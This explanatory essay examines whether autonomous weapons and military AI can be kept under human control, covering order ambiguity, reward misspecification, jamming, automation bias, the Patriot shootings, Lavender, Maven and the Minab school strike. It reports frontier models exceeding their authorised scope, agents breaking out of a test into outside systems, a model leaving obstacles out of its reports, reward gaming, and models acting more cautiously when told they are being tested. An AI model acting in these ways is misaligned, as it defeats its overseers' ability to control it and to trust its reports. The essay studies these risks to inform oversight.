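A soldier who receives this order can ask what "near" means, but a drone must be given a distance before it takes off. A 500-metre circle around the hospital covers more than six times the area of a 200-metre circle. "Armoured vehicles" might include an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out wreck or the commander's own tanks. "18:00" is also ambiguous, because armed forces often use universal time. In Kyiv in winter, a drone set to universal time would keep searching for targets for two hours after the commander expected it to stop.

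*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that an autonomous system needs its constraints and the commander's intent (the purpose behind the order) in a form it can act on. The paper considers military mission orders well suited to this because they set limits and a desired result but leave the method open. It also accepts that a machine can build only a working model of the mission and will not understand it as a person does. This matters most when a situation arises that the order doesn't cover, since soldiers often fill such gaps by asking what the commander is trying to achieve.

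A form with fixed fields would remove much of the ambiguity. The launch software could require a distance, a time zone and a list of vehicle types. But the form would cover only the gaps its designers had foreseen.

Software can misinterpret even a precise order. The risk is greater when a language model translates the commander's words into instructions for a drone. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, points out that a drone following preset waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps) interprets it through its own reasoning, which an enemy can influence with planted information.

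Sahoo proposes testing before deployment whether an agent interprets orders as intended. Operators would write sample orders and record what they meant, a red team would surround the orders with misleading information, and testers would score how closely the agent's interpretations matched the recorded meanings. Because the score is an average, an agent that interpreted 199 orders perfectly and one completely wrongly would score 0.995 out of 1, even if the error sent drones to a hospital.

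Designers can also state a goal badly when they train software by reward. Suppose a program earns 10 points for each armoured vehicle it destroys and loses 5 for each attack near a hospital. Destroying a tank beside the hospital then earns a net 5 points, so training will encourage the program to do it. A much larger penalty would fix this, but it could also teach the program to avoid the whole district and leave most of its lawful targets alone.

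OpenAI published a real but harmless example in 2016. It had trained a program on a boat-racing game in which boats also scored points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets again and again, and never finished the race.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The most famous story of a weapon disobeying orders describes events that never happened, though it follows the same logic. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a person giving final approval. According to PolitiFact, he said that training had reinforced destroying the missiles as the preferred result, so the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission.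 He said that after further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The story spread around the world within days. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". There was no simulated drone, and no real person was harmed.

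The story is therefore not evidence of how military AI behaves. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* compared it to the behaviour of AI agents in a 2016 OpenAI paper, and the worry about badly chosen rewards is reasonable. But the imagined drone kills its operator only because its designers mistakenly gave it points for destroying missile sites even without permission. If it earned points only for approved attacks, it would gain nothing by killing the person who approves them.

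The drone would also need to have learned that operators and towers exist and that attacking them prevents a veto. The detectors and trackers in today's attack drones do not represent any of this.

### Deception, changed conditions and jamming

A drone can understand an order perfectly and still fail to carry it out if it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Besides using decoys, an enemy can exploit the order's limits, for example by sending false satellite signals that make a truck beside the hospital appear to be outside the 500-metre circle. An enemy who knows about the circle could also park tanks inside it. This would violate the laws of war, but a drone that followed its order would not attack the tanks.

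Conditions can change during the four-hour mission. If snow starts to fall at 15:00 and the detector was trained mainly on summer images, the drone's error rate may rise sharply, making it worse at following the same order. A difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift.

The facts behind the order may also change. If the hospital moves its patients to a school at 16:00, a soldier who saw them arrive would probably realise that the restriction should now cover the school. The drone's map would still mark the empty hospital as protected, but not the school.

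The commander might then want to cancel the attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene. The enemy can defeat the drone with a jammer if it stops attacking whenever it loses contact, but if it carries on, the jamming also blocks the commander's order to stop. Encryption can prevent the enemy from forging a stop order, but it can't get a real order through the jamming.

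An AI agent could also receive a correction and fail to act on it properly. In Sahoo's invented scenario, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the instruction but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target.

Sahoo would measure this by dividing the change in behaviour by the change the commander wanted, which gives 0.4 here. To enter service, a system would need to score at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. His framework also restricts an agent to reversible actions if it misses a scheduled check-in with its operator. An attack is irreversible, so a drone that followed this rule could not attack if jamming made it miss a check-in. That would rule out much of what armed forces want autonomy for. Sahoo reports no experiments, and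 nobody knows yet how often real military agents would fail in this way.

### The case that orders can be enforced

A typical attack drone has very little capacity to disobey, because its detection, tracking and steering software has no plan or aim that could conflict with the commander's. If the drone hits the wrong vehicle, that is an error, and engineers can measure such errors and try to reduce them.

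Engineers can also enforce the 18:00 deadline with a clock and the circle around the hospital with a map, whatever the detector reports.

People do not always follow orders reliably either. In October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, but the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The military's investigation blamed human error and failures of equipment and procedure. A map-based limit would probably have prevented the attack if it had the right coordinates and nobody had switched it off.

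Soldiers also disobey deliberately. Some murder prisoners or keep shooting after a ceasefire, perhaps out of fear or a desire for revenge, which software does not feel. If investigators find a fault in a drone's software, engineers can correct it in every drone that runs the same version, while an army cannot retrain all its soldiers quickly.

These are good arguments for narrow systems with simple orders. They do not show that such a weapon obeys better than soldiers do, because no public study appears to compare how often the two fail to follow similar orders in similar conditions. They apply less well to software that learns how to carry out a whole task, because its designers may not know what goals it learned in training.

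### Unpredictable errors and identical software

*Rethinking Technological Readiness* calls complete assurance of alignment "arguably impossible", especially in an open-ended environment. It suggests thresholds instead, so that a system might pass if extensive tests showed no violation of certain constraints. It also says that heavy constraints may make a system less effective.

The more serious problem is that a commander often cannot tell when a machine-learning system is about to fail. Officers know that tired or frightened soldiers make more mistakes, and they can rest a unit or give it an easier task. But a drone's detector can misidentify an object with high confidence, even in an image that looks ordinary to people, so there may be no warning that the drone should be held back.

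Low error rates also add up over a large fleet. Suppose a drone breaks its orders in one mission out of 1,000. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* missions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of at least one violation is about 10% over 100 missions, 63% over 1,000, and 99.3% over 5,000. A failure rate that would be impressively low for one drone therefore means regular violations for a force that flies thousands of missions.

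But missions are not independent if all the drones run the same software. A fault triggered by one kind of fog will affect every drone that flies in that fog. The next table shows a fleet that flies 1,000 missions a day. Every row has a long-run average of one violation per 1,000 missions, and the rows differ only in how the violations are grouped.

| How violations occur | Chance of at least one on a given day | Violations on a bad day | Chance of a year without any |
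|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 | Practically zero |
| In a tenth of the fleet at once, on one day in 100 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| In the whole fleet at once, on one day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 69% |

Shared faults make violations rarer but much larger, so a good record is less reassuring. In the last row, the fleet would probably complete 365,000 missions in its first year without a violation. The usual rule for clean test runs would then put the error rate below about 1 in 120,000, although the true average is 1 in 1,000. The rule fails because missions on the same day share conditions and should count more like a single trial.

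Bad weather comes by chance, but an enemy who finds camouflage that fools the detector can save it for the day of an offensive and use it against the whole fleet.

Soldiers can fail together too, for example when a whole unit receives the same false briefing. But they differ in experience and what they notice, and one of them may question an order. An armed force could copy some of this variety by using different detectors in different drones. It could also try each update on a small part of the fleet first. Both measures cost money, and the second delays improvements that soldiers may need urgently.

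### Frontier models that exceed their instructions

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withdrew it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says internal tests had found the model better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at reporting what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization".

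OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Weapons developers would face the same trade-off. A drone that gives up at the first difficulty is of little use in war, but software trained to overcome difficulties may also try to overcome the restrictions placed on it.

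The withdrawn model was one of several problems at OpenAI that year. In July, agents running on its experimental models left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

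Another incident shows that people may react slowly even when monitoring works. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Many attack drones have shorter flights than that.

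The total number of incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state attorney general's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. Even an agreed total would not give a failure rate, because the number of tasks the agents carried out is not public.

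OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as the commentator thezvi relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two models' alignment was similar on most tests, but that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An officer who relied on such reports might believe that a drone had checked the area around the hospital when it had been unable to.

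None of this shows that a drone with a narrow detector will exceed its orders. No frontier model is publicly known to control an autonomous weapon, and a program that only draws boxes around vehicles has no way to seek extra access or hide a setback. Many of the failures also occurred in tests designed to find them, and some involved models the company never released.

The evidence matters more for software that turns a commander's words into tasks for a swarm, and for weapons that use adapted general-purpose models. It shows that a model can become more capable and less obedient at the same time, so armed forces cannot assume that the next version will follow orders better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

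OpenAI responded partly with a familiar measure, cutting off its models' internet access before resuming training, Bloomberg reported. This limits what a model can do whether or not it obeys. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a plan to let four outside organisations study the company's models. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

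The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would make "unauthorized autonomous action" by a military AI model a reportable incident. It would also require clear procedures for overriding or shutting down high-risk systems. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it would cover AI that only recommends targets. The bill has not become law.

### Language models in simulated crises

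Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. These tests measure judgment more than obedience, but they show how consistently a model would interpret a broad order such as "defend our interests without starting a war".

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender.

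GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. A commander who adds "until 18:00" to an order might therefore also change how the AI carries it out. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. It tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models threatened to use them far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

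Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance in each turn would produce at least one nuclear attack in about 28% of games. The rest is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision from a short list, and because the studies used mostly different models.

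Inconsistency is the more worrying result for anyone who gives orders. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack at least once and something milder at least once, although only the order of the choices had changed. A commander who tested the model once could easily get the wrong impression of it. Consistency alone would not be enough, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear attack most often.

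Neither study shows that people would do better. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in political crises and found that both groups chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The people's choices were near the middle of the range, with some models escalating more and others less.

Models may also behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 27 to almost zero.

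The added sentence also changed which fact influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and public support counted for less. There was no clear general increase in the weight of civilian deaths.

Chupilkin stresses that this does not show deception, but it suggests that an official test could make a model look more cautious than it will be in service. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, which adds to that concern. Military testers could reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary missions and comparing the results with logs from real use.

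### Unlawful orders and coups

A weapon that obeys its commander can also be dangerous, because some commanders give orders that nobody should follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three limits that human operators place on traditional weapons: a person can control only one drone, makes decisions at human speed and "may refuse unethical orders". A weapon that met all five conditions of obedience would remove the third limit.

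The laws of war require soldiers to refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but many obey. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, a few American soldiers refused to fire on villagers, but others killed hundreds of them. Refusal can make a difference even when it isn't universal. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and half-heartedly. Lawmakers were able to meet and vote against martial law within hours, which the Constitutional Court later attributed partly to the soldiers' passivity.

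Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people a coup needs. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is about 1 in 23,000. If ten operators can command the same force with machines, that chance rises to about 90%. Soldiers influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but the plotters could choose ten loyal people far more easily than 1,000.

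One response is to build refusal into the weapon. Sahoo's framework includes a limited version that requires an agent to defer to its operator's explicit commands unless they would violate hard-coded safety constraints. Designers could go further and train a system to judge whether an order is lawful. Such a system might refuse, for example, to attack people who have surrendered or to fire on its own country's parliament.

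The main objection is that such a system would often lack the facts it needs. Whether an attack on a building is lawful can depend on secret intelligence about who is inside, and a drone cannot question the officer who gave the order. An enemy could also exploit the refusals by faking a surrender or painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. A ship's crew could die if their defences wrongly refused to fire.

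Evidence from frontier models also raises doubts about letting a weapon refuse orders. A system needs considerable discretion to reject an order on legal grounds, and the same discretion could let it reject a lawful order or read a permission too broadly. If a company wrote the rules for refusal, its engineers would have a say in military decisions that voters never gave them. If the government wrote them, a president who planned to stay in power illegally might be able to change them first.

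A more modest proposal is for the weapon to pause and refer an order to a second officer or a military lawyer when the order looks unlawful. People would still make the decision, and investigators would have a record. This could work for a planned strike on a building, but there is no time for it during a missile attack, and a drone can't contact anyone if its communications are jammed.

With a simple lock, the weapon would not need to reason about the law. It could be built so that it would not arm inside its own country unless several independent authorities, such as the defence ministry and a court, had each entered a code. Engineers can check such a lock as they would any other boundary. It would be a nuisance in a country fighting an invasion on its own soil, as Ukraine is, and it would not protect foreign civilians. Anyone who controlled the software updates could remove it.

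Governments could instead limit how many armed machines one person may command, or require several people to approve any large operation. That would preserve some of the protection that large armies provide by accident, because a plotter would still have to persuade many people. But it would also lose much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive, and a country that feared a less scrupulous rival would be reluctant to adopt such rules alone.

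## Does a human supervisor keep control of the attack?

A person who approves or watches an attack controls it only if they can find out what the target is and have the time and means to stop the weapon. Supervisors often lack at least one of these, and US forces have hit the wrong targets while people were supervising the machines. In 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly jets that their equipment had labelled as missiles. In 2026, US forces hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site and that AI software had reportedly recommended as a target.

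### What control requires

Suppose a drone's detector has found what it labels a missile launcher, and an officer at a screen can still halt the attack. The officer needs five things:

- *Information* that does not come only from the detector, such as a clear picture or a recent intelligence report. An officer who sees nothing but a box marked "launcher" can only repeat the machine's answer.
- *Time* to study that information before the drone arrives.
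- *Understanding* of when the detector tends to fail, for example that it confuses launchers with timber lorries at dusk.
- *Authority* to stop the attack without asking anyone, and without damaging a career by being cautious.
- *A working link* to the drone.

To keep control of an attack, a human supervisor needs useful information, time to consider it and a working link to the weapon. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. An officer cannot act on excellent video once jamming has cut the link, and an extra minute does not help if there is nothing new to look at.

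Armed forces can put the human decision at different points, and each choice puts pressure on different conditions:

| | Approving each attack | Supervising many attacks | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | Semi-autonomous | Human-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, without supervision |
| If the person does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
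| If the link fails | No new attacks | The person loses the veto | Nothing changes |
| Main weakness | Delay, which tempts people to approve by routine | Errors slip through while the person looks elsewhere | Facts may change after launch |

### Thirty attacks in ten minutes

Suppose one operator is responsible for 30 attacks in ten minutes. The operator has 20 seconds for each only if the attacks come at even intervals and the operator never pauses to use the radio. If the attacks start at random moments instead, there is a 63% chance that at least one more will start during any 20-second check. If the operator has to approve each attack, some will then have to wait. If the operator only has a veto, the weapon may fire while the operator is still looking at a different target.

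Now suppose three of the 30 targets are wrong, and the operator needs a minute to recognise a wrong one. The operator has time to check ten targets, which on average will include one of the three errors.

If the operator must approve every attack, the drones carry out nine attacks, all on real targets, but the operator doesn't check 20 other targets, 18 of which are real. If the drones attack unless the operator objects, they carry out 29 attacks, two of them on wrong targets. In practice the difference may be smaller, because an operator with 20 requests waiting will probably start approving them faster.

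A commander could do better than the supervisor by setting limits before launch. If two of the three wrong targets and six real ones are in a village, banning attacks there leaves 22 attacks and only one error. This works because the commander has hours to study a map and the errors are concentrated in a place that can be identified beforehand. The ban would not protect a bus that later drives into the permitted area.

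### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar, and the crew can either decide when to fire or let the system fire automatically.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. It carried an IFF (identification friend or foe) device, which answers coded radio signals to show that the aircraft is friendly. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a power failure had disabled both the device and the cockpit light that should have warned the crew. The pilot began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet, about 16 miles from a Patriot battery.

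The Patriot computer compared the jet's speed, altitude, angle of descent and other measurements with stored criteria. It then displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer and fired, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

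Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The press report puts the Tornado about one minute's flying time away, while The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction. Both are much longer than 20 seconds, but the crew could not have discovered that the symbol was wrong by looking at it for longer. They needed a second source, such as another radar or a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were.

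The battery's crew had poor access to a human supervisor. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. Here the term means that a battery is working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon is choosing its own targets.

About ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the Patriot system had again misidentified a friendly jet as an enemy missile. In another incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

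The British inquiry blamed the Tornado's loss on several factors. The UK Ministry of Defence summary lists the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement for them, firing doctrine, crew training, the battery's autonomous operation and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry also concluded that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

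These findings suggest that the crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information and training to know when they should. The procedures also pushed them towards firing, because a crew that waits too long to fire at a real anti-radiation missile may die.

It is less clear how far excessive trust in the machine was to blame. Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" and a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes the Army Research Laboratory review that followed in 2004. John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, later wrote a report on the lessons. CNAS (2017) summarised the causes as a "complex mix of human and machine failures".

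*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought the software, arguing that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented the malfunction because the contractors who wrote the software had too little contact with the soldiers who used it. Training can teach a crew to doubt a symbol, but the symbol will still appear when it shouldn't until someone changes the criteria.

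People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* traces the accident partly to software design, so human error was not the only cause. But the case does show that people who have correct data and the final decision may still attack the wrong target if they misread the data under stress.

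### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The largest experiment on it in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with partly hidden pictures and 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

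People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that was right or wrong at random would have agreed with their first answer about half the time, giving them no reason to change it. If nearly all the changes followed disagreement, people changed their answers in a little under half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

People's knowledge of AI modestly affected how often they switched after AI advice. Those with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to see its limits. People also relied on the AI less if they had done well in practice. Those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

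People were more likely to follow an adviser, whether human or AI, when it was described as extensively tested. They followed the well-trained human analyst most often but preferred the AI when both advisers were still in training, so people don't always trust machines more than they trust each other.

The study has important limits. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it is sensible to switch when the advice is right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many had good reason to want help. The evidence about experts is limited, since only 25 people answered both questions about AI perfectly. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that junior soldiers would do the task in much the same way, but they suggest testing people who work in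 national security.

A smaller experiment in 2024 more closely resembled a decision to kill. Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and colleagues showed people brief images and asked them to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Because the robot's advice was random, these reversals are clearer evidence of misplaced trust than a rate that includes switches made after good advice. But these participants were not soldiers either.

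Training alone probably won't prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to examine how an organisation's procedures affect people's use of automation.

Designers could make it harder for operators to approve an attack by reflex. For example, the software could prompt operators to record what they see before it shows the machine's label, so that they have their own judgment to compare with it. This would take extra time, which the operator in the earlier example did not have.

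### Lavender and Gospel

Automation bias also affects decision-support systems, which only propose targets. The most disputed examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Gospel proposes buildings to attack.

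The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender listed before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders.

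Software that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list, so calling it a "database" does not settle much. The important disagreement is about what the analysts did. The account comes from only six officers, though they were describing their own work. The army has access to all the information, but it also has an obvious interest in denying the account. It has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one, which would help settle the disagreement.

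The need for speed is also a weak excuse for a 20-second check. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. An army at war could spare six people. But more checking would not help much if the analysts only saw the same data that Lavender used.

Lavender fires nothing, but if officers approve its list after checking little more than sex, the software has in effect selected the targets.

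### The Maven Smart System

The main American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it works, based on a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to carry out the attack, including which munitions to use.

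*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 all the combatant commands had licences for it.

The comparison with 2003 covers the number of staff but not the number of mistakes. Many of the 2,000 people probably spent their time copying information from one system to another, which no one's safety depends on. But some of them may also have noticed mistakes. If 20 people handle the same number of targets, each is responsible for 100 times as many, and there are fewer chances for someone to remember that a building has changed hands.

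US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude with it to help identify points of interest, according to The New York Times (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people worked on the targets at once and much of the planning came earlier. The number of targets does indicate how much checking the staff had to finish before the war started.

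### The school in Minab

US forces also hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, calls it the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. In October, officials said it was still going on, but Bloomberg's sources said it had been nearly complete for months. The report was still unpublished in November, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

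The error began in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Guard naval unit, but satellite images had shown signs of civilian use, including a playground, for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the database. Just Security, a legal website, also reports that a preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated coding of the target.

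NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the school into Maven with this wrong classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the company has since built tools to re-check intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The officials also blamed the rush to prepare an overwhelming first attack and the cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians.

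CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If both accounts are right, some staff relied on software to catch old data while others ignored software warnings about it. The New Arab's report does not say whether the platform was part of Maven.

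The public evidence does not show that AI decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, has said he believes a person made the decision with help from AI. The evidence also does not show that the strike depended on Maven. The wrong entry was years old, and planners working by hand could have used it too.

Requiring a person to approve the strike would not have been enough to prevent it, because an officer who looked up the target would have found a database entry that confirmed it. A check against an independent source might have worked better. Some targeting experts have proposed software that would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This use of AI would give supervisors more control.

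### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that April, while its inquiry into the school was under way. The text is not classified, but the department has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include attacks, the supervisor would go from approving attacks to vetoing them, and inattention would let an attack proceed instead of preventing it. "Actions" could also cover less dangerous steps, such as sending a drone to take another look at a building. The quoted passages do not specify which steps AI would initiate.

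The document also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation does not replace human thinking. It adds material on reducing harm to civilians. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process that had taken several years, so they are not necessarily a response to the war with Iran.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

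The statement and the doctrine do not strictly contradict each other, because the statement describes the present and the new chapter describes a possible future. But the statement is weaker than it sounds. It is not a rule, since US policy requires appropriate human judgment rather than a human in the loop. It also does not define a critical decision or cover how much the human in the loop knows. By official accounts, humans kept the final decision on targets in the war with Iran, but that did not protect the school in Minab.

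Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a commander who distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But a system that supports people can still end up controlling the outcome if they almost never reject what it proposes. The Pentagon could measure this by recording how often staff overrule Maven, and by adding known errors to its lists in exercises to see how many staff catch.

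### Who is responsible for a wrongful attack?

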